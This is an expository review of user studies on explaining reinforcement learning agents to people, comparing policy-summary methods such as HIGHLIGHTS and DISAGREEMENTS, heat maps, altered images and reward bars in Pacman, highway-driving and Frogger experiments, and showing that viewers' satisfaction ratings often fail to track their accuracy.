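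Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) concluded in the journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, that their original models did not fully capture how people extrapolate, and they proposed a stronger one. In the 2017 experiments, participants rated their confidence in their answers but did not rate the clips, so the results don't show which clips people would prefer. The score also combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

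In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) addressed a related problem, that ordinary clips may never show the places where a person later has to predict the agent's behavior. They trained an agent in one room of a four-room gridworld and asked people what it would do in another room, where it usually failed. Some participants saw ten random clips from the training room. Others saw clips from the same room around states where the agent strongly favored one action, a selection similar to HIGHLIGHTS. A third group saw what the agent did after a separate program steered it to varied places across the map.

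| Clips shown | Picking the agent's next moves from three videos | Predicting success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Strongly favored actions | 15% | 64% |
| Varied starting places | 36% | 69% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

With ten people in each group, the varied clips were significantly better on the first task, but people who saw them still scored only about chance. The other clips misled people, because an agent that does well in every training clip looks competent, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. On the second task, the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers report no ratings of the clips, so this study too provides evidence only about accuracy.

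### What action prediction measures

People can sometimes choose between two agents from a single clue, such as the clip of Pacman eating a ghost in the Pacman experiments. To predict an agent's actions, they need a rule that also applies to new states. Prediction tasks also test whether people can foresee an agent's mistakes.

People can predict an agent's actions well without knowing how good the agent is. In the HIV study, people who matched bar charts could often name the next treatment, but they couldn't tell from this method whether the treatment worked. A patient choosing between two such systems would need to know that.

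In prediction tasks, people may answer from their own sense of what is sensible, so if the agent is competent and the game familiar, they can be right without learning anything from the summary. Lage and colleagues left Pacman out of their human study because they expected people to have more preconceptions about it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that next actions can be easy to guess. They add that a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal.

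Simple accuracy also counts harmless and disastrous errors equally. In one of the HIV simulations, a modeled viewer predicted many actions wrongly, yet the policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the real one. Some researchers therefore measure regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the agent's best path. In the mud example, wrongly predicting that the robot would cross two squares of mud has a regret of two points.

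### Predictions and ratings in the same study

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) measured both prediction accuracy and viewers' ratings. They taught 216 people about robots in three gridworlds and asked them to predict whole paths on new maps. One method selected clips that would contradict what a viewer was likely to believe after the previous clips. The baseline also assumed inverse reinforcement learning but did not account for those beliefs. Accuracy on the hardest maps was 44% with the belief-based clips and 37% with the baseline, while accuracy on the easiest was 83% and 90%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People found the belief-based clips more effortful (p = 0.03) but not significantly more or less informative (p = 0.08). Neither overall accuracy nor the informativeness ratings showed the trade-off between easy and hard maps.

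Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) found a clearer divergence when they added tests to the clips in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. They compared three ways of teaching two gridworld tasks, with 68 people in each group. One group saw only a fixed series of clips. A second also took short tests and saw the correct answers, and a third received further clips and tests on whatever they had got wrong. The median number of clips and tests was the same in every group.

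The third group's average regret on new maps was 0.24, 43% lower than the 0.42 of the group that saw only clips (p = 0.027). But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the robot (p = 0.41) or how much they felt each step had helped (p = 0.22). On the harder task, people who took tests without getting further clips rated the teaching as less usable than people who saw only clips did, although their predictions were not significantly worse. Some of them wanted more clips to clear up their confusion, and Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their understanding and get no help with it.

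People's ratings did reflect the difficulty of the task, however. Every participant learned both tasks, and on average they rated their understanding at 3.90 out of 5 for the easier one and 3.34 for the harder one, where their regret was more than twice as high. Their ratings may have missed the benefit of the teaching because each person experienced only one teaching method and had no other to compare it with.

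## Recognizing agents trained on different rewards: summaries with and without heat maps

The Pacman agents in the 2018 experiments all had the same goal and differed only in skill. Huber and colleagues trained Pacman agents on different reward functions and tested whether summaries help people recognize what each agent pursues and which agent plays better. After each task, participants reported how satisfied they were. Clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved accuracy in both tasks but raised satisfaction significantly in only one. Some participants also saw saliency maps, heat maps laid over the game to show which parts of the screen influenced the agent's decision. These maps made little difference to accuracy or satisfaction.

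### Three reward functions and four kinds of summary

All three agents trained for five million steps on the Atari version of Pacman. The regular agent learned from the game's own points. In this version, a cherry is worth 100 points, and ghosts eaten in succession are worth 200 points at first, rising to 1,600. The power-pill agent earned rewards only for power pills. The ghost-fearing agent learned from the game's points but also received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught Pacman. The regular agent has a reason to avoid ghosts too, because it earns nothing more once Pacman is dead, so it differs less from the ghost-fearing agent than you might expect from their names.

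Huber and colleagues recruited 133 participants through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or frequency-based summaries, with or without heat maps. Every summary had five clips of 21 states. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV used the importance formula that compares the best action with the second-best.

The heat maps rely on the fact that these agents compute their Q-values with a neural network, which takes in the pixels of the last four frames and processes them in several layers. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the Q-value of the action under analysis and works backward. At each layer it divides the value among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. In the standard version, unit j receives this share of the relevance Rₖ of a unit k in the next layer:

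Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ is unit j's contribution to unit k, with negative contributions set to zero. If three units contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 10, they receive relevance of 6, 3 and 1. Huber and colleagues changed this rule in some of the image-processing layers so that the largest contributor receives all 10. The standard version highlighted nearly every object in the maze, while the changed version highlighted a small area around Pacman.

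To check that the heat maps depend on what an agent has learned, the researchers scrambled the network's weights layer by layer. The maps changed, but they reflected the last layers too weakly to distinguish between actions. A viewer could therefore see that the area around Pacman mattered without learning why the agent went left instead of right.

### How the researchers scored the answers

In the strategy task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. Huber and colleagues scored the objects with this key, in which blue ghosts are the edible ones:

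| Agent | Objects that earn 1 point | Objects that cost half a point | Objects that cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-pill | Pacman, power pill | None | Normal pill, ghost, blue ghost, cherry |
| Regular | Pacman, blue ghost | Normal pill, power pill, ghost, cherry | None |
| Ghost-fearing | Pacman, ghost, blue ghost | Normal pill, power pill, cherry | None |

Pacman counts as correct for every agent because all of them rely on his position. The highest possible total is 7, and a person who picked three objects at random for each agent would average −0.25.

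The answer key is only partly based on the reward functions. The regular agent earns points for power pills and needs them to eat ghosts, yet participants lost half a point for picking them because the researchers judged that the agent did not focus on them. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for an agent's reasoning, and that an agent may not look at the objects it is rewarded for the way a person would.

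People could also get a high total without telling the agents apart. Someone who answered "Pacman and blue ghosts" for all three would score 4, more than any group averaged. A more direct measure is how often people identified each agent's specific goal, and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups did better than the frequency-based groups on that too.

An independent coder sorted the ideas in participants' written descriptions into 16 groups. Each correct idea added a point, each wrong one subtracted a point, and true but incidental remarks scored zero. One participant wrote that an agent mainly avoided ghosts while eating normal pills and did not seem to chase the ghosts after a power pill. As a description of the ghost-fearing agent, this would gain a point for saying that the agent avoided ghosts and lose one for saying that it didn't chase them after a power pill.

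The agent selection task worked as in the 2018 experiments, with one choice for each of the three pairs of agents. The correct choice was still the agent with the higher average game score, whatever reward it had trained on. So participants had to judge how many points a strategy scores, which is harder than recognizing the strategy.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

| Summary | Object selection, out of 7 | Agent selection, out of 3 | Satisfaction in the strategy task, 1 to 5 |
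|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based | 1.5 | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.63 |
| Frequency-based with heat maps | 0.73 | 1.95 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with heat maps | 2.55 | 2.13 | 3.52 |

Without heat maps, people chose the better agent more often after HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than after frequency-based ones (p = 0.014). People who saw the frequency-based clips did barely better than random guessing, which would give 1.5 correct choices out of three. The result extends the 2018 findings to agents that use neural networks and differ in their goals. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group still got about 30% of its choices wrong.

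Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also led to higher scores in object selection, both without heat maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Even these scores were only a little over a third of the maximum.

As with accuracy in the strategy task, satisfaction was higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with frequency-based clips, both without heat maps (p = 0.021) and with them (p = 0.035). These p-values are one-sided, meaning the tests could detect only an effect in the direction the researchers had predicted. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, and the satisfaction result with heat maps would then miss the 0.05 threshold.

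After agent selection, the people who had seen HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without heat maps were again the most satisfied, but their lead over the frequency-based group was not significant (p = 0.147). Largely the same people had rated the same kinds of summary after the strategy task, although the researchers excluded five people from the analysis of that task and 11 from agent selection because they had not watched enough of the videos. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had clearly improved people's choices, but the satisfaction ratings alone would have provided little evidence of this. Among the groups with heat maps, neither accuracy (p = 0.18) nor satisfaction (p = 0.235) differed significantly in agent selection.

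These results do not establish that satisfaction depends on the task. A p-value of 0.147 is compatible with a real but modest effect, and Huber and colleagues did not test whether the effect on satisfaction was smaller in one task than in the other. The questionnaire was also poorly suited to detecting such a difference, because only one of the four statements that people without heat maps rated mentioned the task they had just done. The other three were about the videos in general.

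People who saw frequency-based clips with heat maps had half the object selection score of those who saw the clips without them (0.73 against 1.5), but were almost as satisfied (3.12 against 3.17). Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped (p = 0.965). Testing whether they did harm would give a p-value of about 0.035, which hints that they did. But this may be a chance result, since nobody predicted it and the researchers ran many tests. The satisfaction averages are not strictly comparable, because people who saw heat maps rated an extra statement about whether the green highlighting was useful.

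### Why the heat maps helped so little

Heat maps did not significantly improve any score and did not raise satisfaction in either task. Two differences in accuracy came close to significance. With frequency-based clips, people who saw heat maps chose the better agent somewhat more often than people who didn't (1.95 against 1.63, p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who saw heat maps wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 points against 1.50, p = 0.088).

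The descriptions were better mainly because people noticed that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. This observation earned a point for all three agents, so the heat maps may have raised the score by revealing something the agents had in common. Huber and colleagues see heat maps and well-chosen clips as complementary, since heat maps show what an agent attends to and the clips show what it is trying to achieve. That is reasonable, but the clips are more useful for telling apart agents with different goals.

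Most participants seem to have made little use of the heat maps. Fewer than a third of the justifications for answers in the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was even smaller in agent selection. One participant wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant."

Others may have misread the heat maps. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned what was important spread their attention over the maze, and some people thought such an agent was good because it seemed to take more into account. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

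Experience with AI might help people avoid this mistake. Nineteen participants had taken a course on AI or done research in it, and 17 of them remained in the analysis of agent selection:

| Summary | Average correct out of 3, people with AI expertise | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Frequency-based with heat maps | 2.25 | 1.95 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with heat maps | 2.5 | 2.13 |

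Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heat maps may be better suited to developers debugging an agent than to ordinary users. However, these averages come from four or five people per group, so one different answer would move them by at least 0.2. The researchers had not planned the comparison and did not test it.

The researchers suspected that heat maps may also be hard to follow in a moving video. But people did no better with still images in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, in which 100 people tried to work out which of four goals a Pacman agent had. With a heat map of a single moment, they were right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only about 24% of those were correct.

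The most successful explanation in that study was a short video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, with 53% of answers correct. With a one-line description of the agent's next action, only 28.7% were correct, yet people rated it almost as helpful as the video for understanding the goal (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5). The study used a different heat map algorithm and did not combine heat maps with clips, so it doesn't directly test the 2021 design, but it does make it less likely that the moving video was the problem in that design.

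Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy in the 2021 study. In the strategy task, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without heat maps were slightly more confident than the other groups, spent less time on each agent and paused the videos less. People who saw the same clips with heat maps were slightly less confident but scored just as well in object selection. The more confident group also gave more answers that the coder classed as unjustified, averaging 0.66 per person against 0.38 in the next-highest group. Huber and colleagues did not follow up this difference, which did not recur in agent selection. They also checked whether people were more confident when they were right and found no notable differences between the groups.

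### Altered images instead of heat maps

A heat map shows where an agent is looking but not why. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) showed people how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, if Pacman takes a detour to a power pill but would take the direct route in an altered image with no ghost in the way, he was probably avoiding the ghost. Other researchers have added bars that break down the rewards an agent expects.

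Participants saw five still images for each of three Pacman agents, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, along with the action the agent took in each. Two groups could also move a slider that turned each image into an altered version meant to make the agent choose a different action. One group saw alterations made by an existing method, and the other saw alterations made by the researchers' new method. Neither method reliably produced the intended action. When the researchers fed the altered images back to the agents, the agents switched to that action in 46% to 59% of cases with the new method and 20% to 28% with the old one.

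The scoring was stricter than in 2021. Each agent had a different key object (blue ghosts, power pills or normal ghosts), and participants earned a point only if they picked that object and no other except Pacman. Someone who gave the same answer for all three agents could earn at most one of the three points, so a high score now required telling the agents apart.

People who saw no altered images averaged 0.8 points, compared with 1.18 for the old method and 1.65 for the new one. The new method's advantage over no altered images was significant (p = 0.001). That advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the new method's group but none from the group without altered images. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, so the people who remained may have been more diligent.

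In the strategy task, people were more satisfied without altered images, although the new method's images had helped them most. People who saw no altered images gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5, against 3.20 for people who saw the old method's images (p = 0.004). For the new method, Huber and colleagues tested only whether it raised satisfaction, and the p-value was 0.996. A value so close to 1 in a one-sided test means that people were less satisfied with the new method's images than with none. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered images, and the researchers suggest that interpreting the images also took extra effort.

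Although understanding improved, neither kind of altered image significantly helped participants choose which of two agents should play for them to score more points, or which should play to survive longer. Huber and colleagues think people need to know the game well enough to judge what a strategy will achieve. For example, an aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

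## Ranking an agent's priorities: summaries with and without reward bars

Reward bars chart how much future reward an agent expects from each source when it takes an action. With heat maps and altered images, viewers have to infer this. Septon and colleagues added reward bars to policy summaries and asked people to rank the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pacman. People ranked the priorities more accurately with reward bars than with video clips, but their ratings differed little between the two.

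### How the bars work

An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it shows which action an agent prefers but not why. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward, or component, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Researchers first used reward decomposition to speed up learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed showing people the separate values as bars.

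Suppose a car is in the second lane from the right on a highway. It earns rewards for changing lanes, for speed and for being in the right-most lane. With these invented values, it moves right:

| Action | Lane changes | Speed | Right-most lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 14 | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| Stay in lane | 11 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Move left | 14 | 3 | 4 | 21 |

A viewer who saw only this move would probably conclude that the agent's main priority is being in the right-most lane. The bars show that it expects more reward from lane changes (14) than from the right-most lane (9), so it probably won't stay there long.

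The tallest bar does not always explain the choice, however. Lane changes contribute 14 points whether the car moves right or left, and the right-most lane accounts for all of the 5-point advantage of moving right. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also plot the differences between two actions' bars. In the highway domain, Septon and colleagues showed the bars for every action, so participants could make this comparison themselves. In Pacman, they showed only the chosen action's bars because several of the game's actions are redundant.

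Septon and colleagues argue that the bars reflect how the agent actually makes decisions, since it learns these values in training and acts on their sum. But they trained their agents with a method called hybrid reward architecture, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had found unreliable. This method calculates each component's value as if the agent would pursue only that reward from the next step on. In one small gridworld, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. Walking into the wall got a higher value because the agent added the value of going for some gold to the value of going for the treasure, as though it could do both.

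The bars can therefore show the numbers behind a choice accurately and still poorly predict what the agent will earn. Septon and colleagues checked that decomposition did not harm performance on the highway, where an agent with separate components averaged 39 points and an ordinary one averaged 38. This does not show that the separate values were correct.

### Drivers and Pacman agents with different priorities

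The four highway drivers earned different rewards:

| Driver | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every driver also lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the drive. The three Pacman agents prioritized normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts, respectively. Septon and colleagues created these priorities by multiplying the rewards by different weights. For the power-pill agent, for example, everything except power pills counted for a hundredth of its usual value.

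The researchers recruited 164 people for each environment through Mechanical Turk. After screening, 127 remained for the highway and 159 for Pacman. Each person saw one of four kinds of summary. Two groups watched clips, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in Pacman) for one group and by the frequency-based baseline for the other. The other two groups saw a still image from the middle of each of those clips, with reward bars underneath. Each summary had eight scenes on the highway and five in Pacman.

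Participants then compared pairs of rewards. For example, they judged whether Pacman cared more about normal pills, more about power pills, or about both equally.

### Where the bars helped

Reward bars improved accuracy in both environments. On the highway, each group with bars did better than each group with clips (p between 0.014 and 0.018), and the same was true in Pacman (p < 0.001 for every comparison).

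The choice of scenes mattered less. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more correct answers than frequency-based clips in Pacman (p = 0.002), but not in the highway environment. Among people who saw reward bars, selecting scenes with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference in either environment.

Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS clips did not help on the highway because drivers can behave in only a few ways there. The best-minus-worst importance formula may also have contributed, because the worst action on a highway often causes a crash. All four drivers had reason to avoid crashes, so clips of near misses would mostly show behavior they shared.

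Septon and colleagues report separate results for two agents whose top priorities were close. The Fast and Furious agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills differed only slightly.

| Summary | Correct for Fast and Furious | Correct for Blue Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Frequency-based scenes with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
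| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Frequency-based clips | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Even guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For Fast and Furious, both groups that watched clips scored below the chance level of a third. The result for HIGHLIGHTS clips is compatible with guessing (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), while the interval for frequency-based clips only just reaches a third (0.03 to 0.33). Some viewers may have mistaken a driver that wants to go fast for one that is rewarded for changing lanes, because a fast driver has to change lanes to pass slower cars, and a lane change is easier to notice than a small gain in speed. To tell the two motives apart, viewers would need to see the driver on an empty road, where one that keeps changing lanes is probably doing so for the reward.

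The bars avoid this problem because they separate rewards that the agent earns through the same behavior. But they helped much less with the Blue Ghost agent. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars were right about as often as people who watched the HIGHLIGHTS clips (0.31 against 0.30), and people who saw bars for frequency-based scenes did worse (0.20). One possible reason is that each set of bars describes a single moment. In a typical moment no ghost is edible and there are plenty of pills, so the chart may give little sign that the agent prefers ghosts.

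Septon and colleagues conclude that combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars helps when an agent's priorities are close, but the evidence for this is weak. For Fast and Furious, the intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely (0.41 to 0.69 and 0.34 to 0.54), and for Blue Ghost the combination was no better than HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. Dazed and Confused had the same 8-to-5 gap between its top two rewards, but they report no separate results for it.

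### Ratings that stayed flat

After answering, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and their satisfaction from 1 to 7. In the highway environment, neither rating differed between the groups, although participants who saw reward bars had answered more accurately.

In Pacman, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 for HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and both kinds of summary with bars, compared with 4.93 for frequency-based clips alone. Participants thus rated the least informative summary lowest, although Septon and colleagues report no significance test for this gap. People who saw bars were clearly more accurate than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, but about equally satisfied.

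The questionnaire's wording is a less likely reason here than in the heat map study, because four of the five statements were about whether the material helped people recognize the agents' strategies or do the survey's tasks. A more likely reason is that people who watched clips had no chart to compare them with.

### A question that suited the bars

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their question may have been particularly suited to reward bars. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the chart had a labeled bar for each reward. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". High accuracy may therefore show that people can read a bar chart, rather than that they understand how the agent will behave. Gyevnar and Towers warn of a similar problem with asking people to identify an agent's goal, because an explanation that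 reveals the full goal would defeat the purpose of the test.

The problem is greater in Pacman because the researchers decided the correct answers by watching each agent play several full games and looking at its actions and its Q-values, which the bars also display. The normal-pill agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. The researchers still ranked normal pills first, because the maze has so many that they account for most of the agent's expected total. A participant who correctly worked out the value of each object would therefore have got the order wrong. On the highway, the correct answers followed from the reward settings, so overlap between the bars and the answer key cannot explain why the bars helped there.

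*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on a different task, with 124 people who had no background in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each participant saw reward bars, heat maps, both or neither as explanations of the agent's choices. Participants predicted each attack before seeing any explanation of it, and described the agent's method at the end.

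People who saw bars, with or without heat maps, described the agent better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The bars also helped some of them find a flaw in the agent, which greatly overestimated the harm it would do to its allies because it had sometimes attacked them at random during training. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. They had to recognize that the bars did not fit the situation, which takes more than picking out the tallest bar.

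The bars did not consistently help people predict the agent's next attack. At one decision point, the agent's own health was crucial, and everyone who had seen bars without heat maps got the answer wrong. At three others, people who had seen both bars and heat maps did worst, and people who had seen neither did best. Anderson and colleagues think the amount of information overwhelmed some participants. Knowing what an agent values may not be enough to predict its next move, because the viewer also has to work out which action will earn the most reward.

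A chart of expected rewards can also fail to help people identify an agent's goal if it leaves out where the rewards come from. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested four explanations, including a chart and short text that showed how much reward a Pacman agent expected at each of the next 40 steps but did not divide the rewards by source. People identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time with this chart and 53% of the time with a short video, the reverse of the ranking Septon and colleagues found.

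The chart worked well for only one of the four goals, that of an agent that lost points for every moment it stayed alive. People recognized this agent 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. People also felt they understood the chart least of all the explanations, giving it an average rating of 3.01 out of 5. They gave heat maps 3.23, although they had done worse with heat maps than with the chart. These results suggest that much of the bars' advantage comes from their labels.

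### Still images against video

In the study by Septon and colleagues, the groups with reward bars saw still images, while the groups without them watched video. The researchers used still images with the bars because the bars change from state to state and take time to read. No group saw still images without bars or video with them, so the difference in accuracy could come from the bars, the still images or both. Still images might help by giving people time to study a scene, or hurt by leaving out what happened before and after it.

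A follow-up experiment makes it unlikely that still images explain the whole benefit. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, trained three highway-driving agents with the same rewards as the Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. They tested a new kind of video showing what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. The program generates the alternative by forcing the agent to take that action and then letting it follow its usual policy for a few steps. A red rectangle marks the alternative path.

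Participants again compared pairs of rewards, and could answer that the agent was indifferent, as Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, explain in a short account of the project. The first experiment had 115 people after exclusions, each of whom saw one kind of summary:

| Summary | Accuracy | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 0.31 | 5.40 |
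| Videos with the alternative path | 0.42 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 5.06 |
| Videos with the alternative path, plus reward bars | 0.64 | 5.29 |

Adding bars to the videos with the alternative path raised accuracy from 0.42 to 0.64 (p < 0.001). Both groups watched video, so the bars must have helped. Accuracy was lowest with ordinary clips, at about the level of guessing, but average satisfaction was highest. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so they don't show that people liked ordinary clips more, but satisfaction did not rise even when accuracy doubled.

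In the second experiment, 49 people saw all the formats except ordinary clips, with a different agent in each. Accuracy was again highest with videos and bars together (0.63, against 0.48 for bars alone and 0.40 for videos alone), and average satisfaction again barely varied, from 5.04 to 5.16. But Amitai and colleagues also asked people to rank the three formats, and 28 put the videos alone first, while 26 put the combination last, which one participant found "too confusing".

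The combination always came last in the session, so tiredness may have counted against it. Ranking also forces people to put one format last even if they like them all. Still, even when people could compare the formats, most did not favor the one that had helped them most. The satisfaction ratings were nearly identical and did not predict how unpopular that format would be in the ranking.

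## Showing where two agents disagree: better choices without a clear preference

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent on its own, even when the viewer's task is to compare two. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead builds summaries from the moments when two agents would act differently. In Frogger, people who saw these summaries picked the better player far more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, but they were not significantly more satisfied or confident. In a second experiment, with highway-driving agents, participants saw both kinds of summary and had no clear preference, and the gain in accuracy was much smaller.

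### How separate summaries can hide a difference

Two competent agents may assign high importance to the same states and act alike in them. Take two invented Frogger agents, with importance measured as the best Q-value minus the second-best:

| Situation | Importance for agent A | Importance for agent B | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car is about to hit the frog | 40 | 38 | Hops back | Hops back |
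| The frog's log is drifting off the screen | 30 | 33 | Hops forward | Hops forward |
| There is a gap in the traffic | 6 | 4 | Crosses | Waits |

If each summary has room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the car and the log for both agents, and the summaries look the same. A viewer never learns that A crosses at gaps where B waits, even if this happens dozens of times per game and explains most of the difference in their scores. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would not help, because it adds variety within one agent's summary without comparing that agent to the other.

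Two agents' summaries can also be hard to compare when they show different situations. A viewer who sees one frog on the road and the other on the river can't tell how the second frog would have handled the road.

### How DISAGREEMENTS works

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, has one agent, the leader, play a simulated game. In every state, it also looks up which action the other agent, the disagreer, would take. If the two actions differ, it lets the disagreer take over for h steps (5 in Frogger, 10 in the highway game). It then records where the disagreer ends up, rewinds the game to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue.

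After ten games, the agents swap roles. This matters because the leader determines which situations come up. A frog that rarely gets across the road would produce few disagreements on the river when it leads.

Many disagreements between two agents are unimportant. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared pairs of simulated drivers that had the same reward function and the same amount of training. Over 1,000 drives, the drivers in each pair still chose different actions about 1,800 to 2,900 times. An algorithm that can show only five clips therefore needs a way to rank the disagreements.

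Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by where the agents end up. The 2021 version of their paper describes another option, which is to measure how strongly each agent favors its own action over the other's at the moment of disagreement. But two cars might pass a slower one on different sides, each with a low Q-value for the other's choice, and still end up in the same place a few steps later.

The agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales them to run from 0 to 1 for each agent:

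Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's states and actions. An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there, and the algorithm adds the two agents' values together to get V(s). The importance of a disagreement is the gap between the two end states:

I = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L is the state the leader reaches h steps after the disagreement, and s_D is the state the disagreer reaches. In this invented example, agent A leads, and each sum gives A's value first:

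| Disagreement | Value of A's end state | Value of B's end state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crosses at a gap in the traffic, B waits | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.4 |
| A goes around a car on the left, B on the right | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25 | 0.05 |

The first disagreement ranks far higher. Even B values having crossed more than still waiting, so it may choose to wait because it overestimates the danger of crossing.

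The algorithm builds the summary from the five highest-ranked disagreements, skipping clips that overlap too much or that begin or end in the same state. Both agents appear on the screen together. In an example from *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023), two cars start from the same position. The car in a red box stays in the top lane, and the car in a black box moves to the bottom lane.

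The method needs both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can rewind. It also can't reveal a mistake that both agents make, since they don't disagree there. Someone comparing two self-driving cars might learn which one brakes earlier without learning that neither brakes for cyclists. Each summary covers one pair, so comparing ten agents with one another would take summaries of 45 pairs, while HIGHLIGHTS would need only ten summaries.

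### Choosing the better Frogger player

The first experiment used three agents. Expert trained for 2,000 games and scored about 110,000 points on average. LimitedVision also trained for 2,000 games but was less able to detect oncoming cars, and scored about 55,000. Mid-range trained for 1,000 games and scored about 50,000.

Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one kind of summary. Participants chose the better player in each of the three pairs and earned ten cents for each correct choice. The HIGHLIGHTS group saw one video of each agent. The DISAGREEMENTS group saw two videos of each pair, with a different agent leading in each.

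| Pair | Lead of DISAGREEMENTS in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and LimitedVision | About 49 points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and Mid-range | About 49 points | 0.000017 |
| LimitedVision and Mid-range | About 24 points | 0.018 |

The leads in the table come from the effect sizes in the 2021 version (0.488, 0.486 and 0.244). These are rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between two groups' success rates when every answer is either right or wrong. The paper prints the first two p-values as 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, which literally equal about 0.10 and 0.07, but leads this large among 74 people fit 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

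The DISAGREEMENTS group led by 49 points on the two pairs that included the Expert. No group can score above 100%, so the HIGHLIGHTS group was right at most 51% of the time on those pairs. Unless the DISAGREEMENTS group was almost perfect, the HIGHLIGHTS group did worse than chance. Yet these should have been the easier pairs, because the Expert scored about twice as much as either of the other agents.

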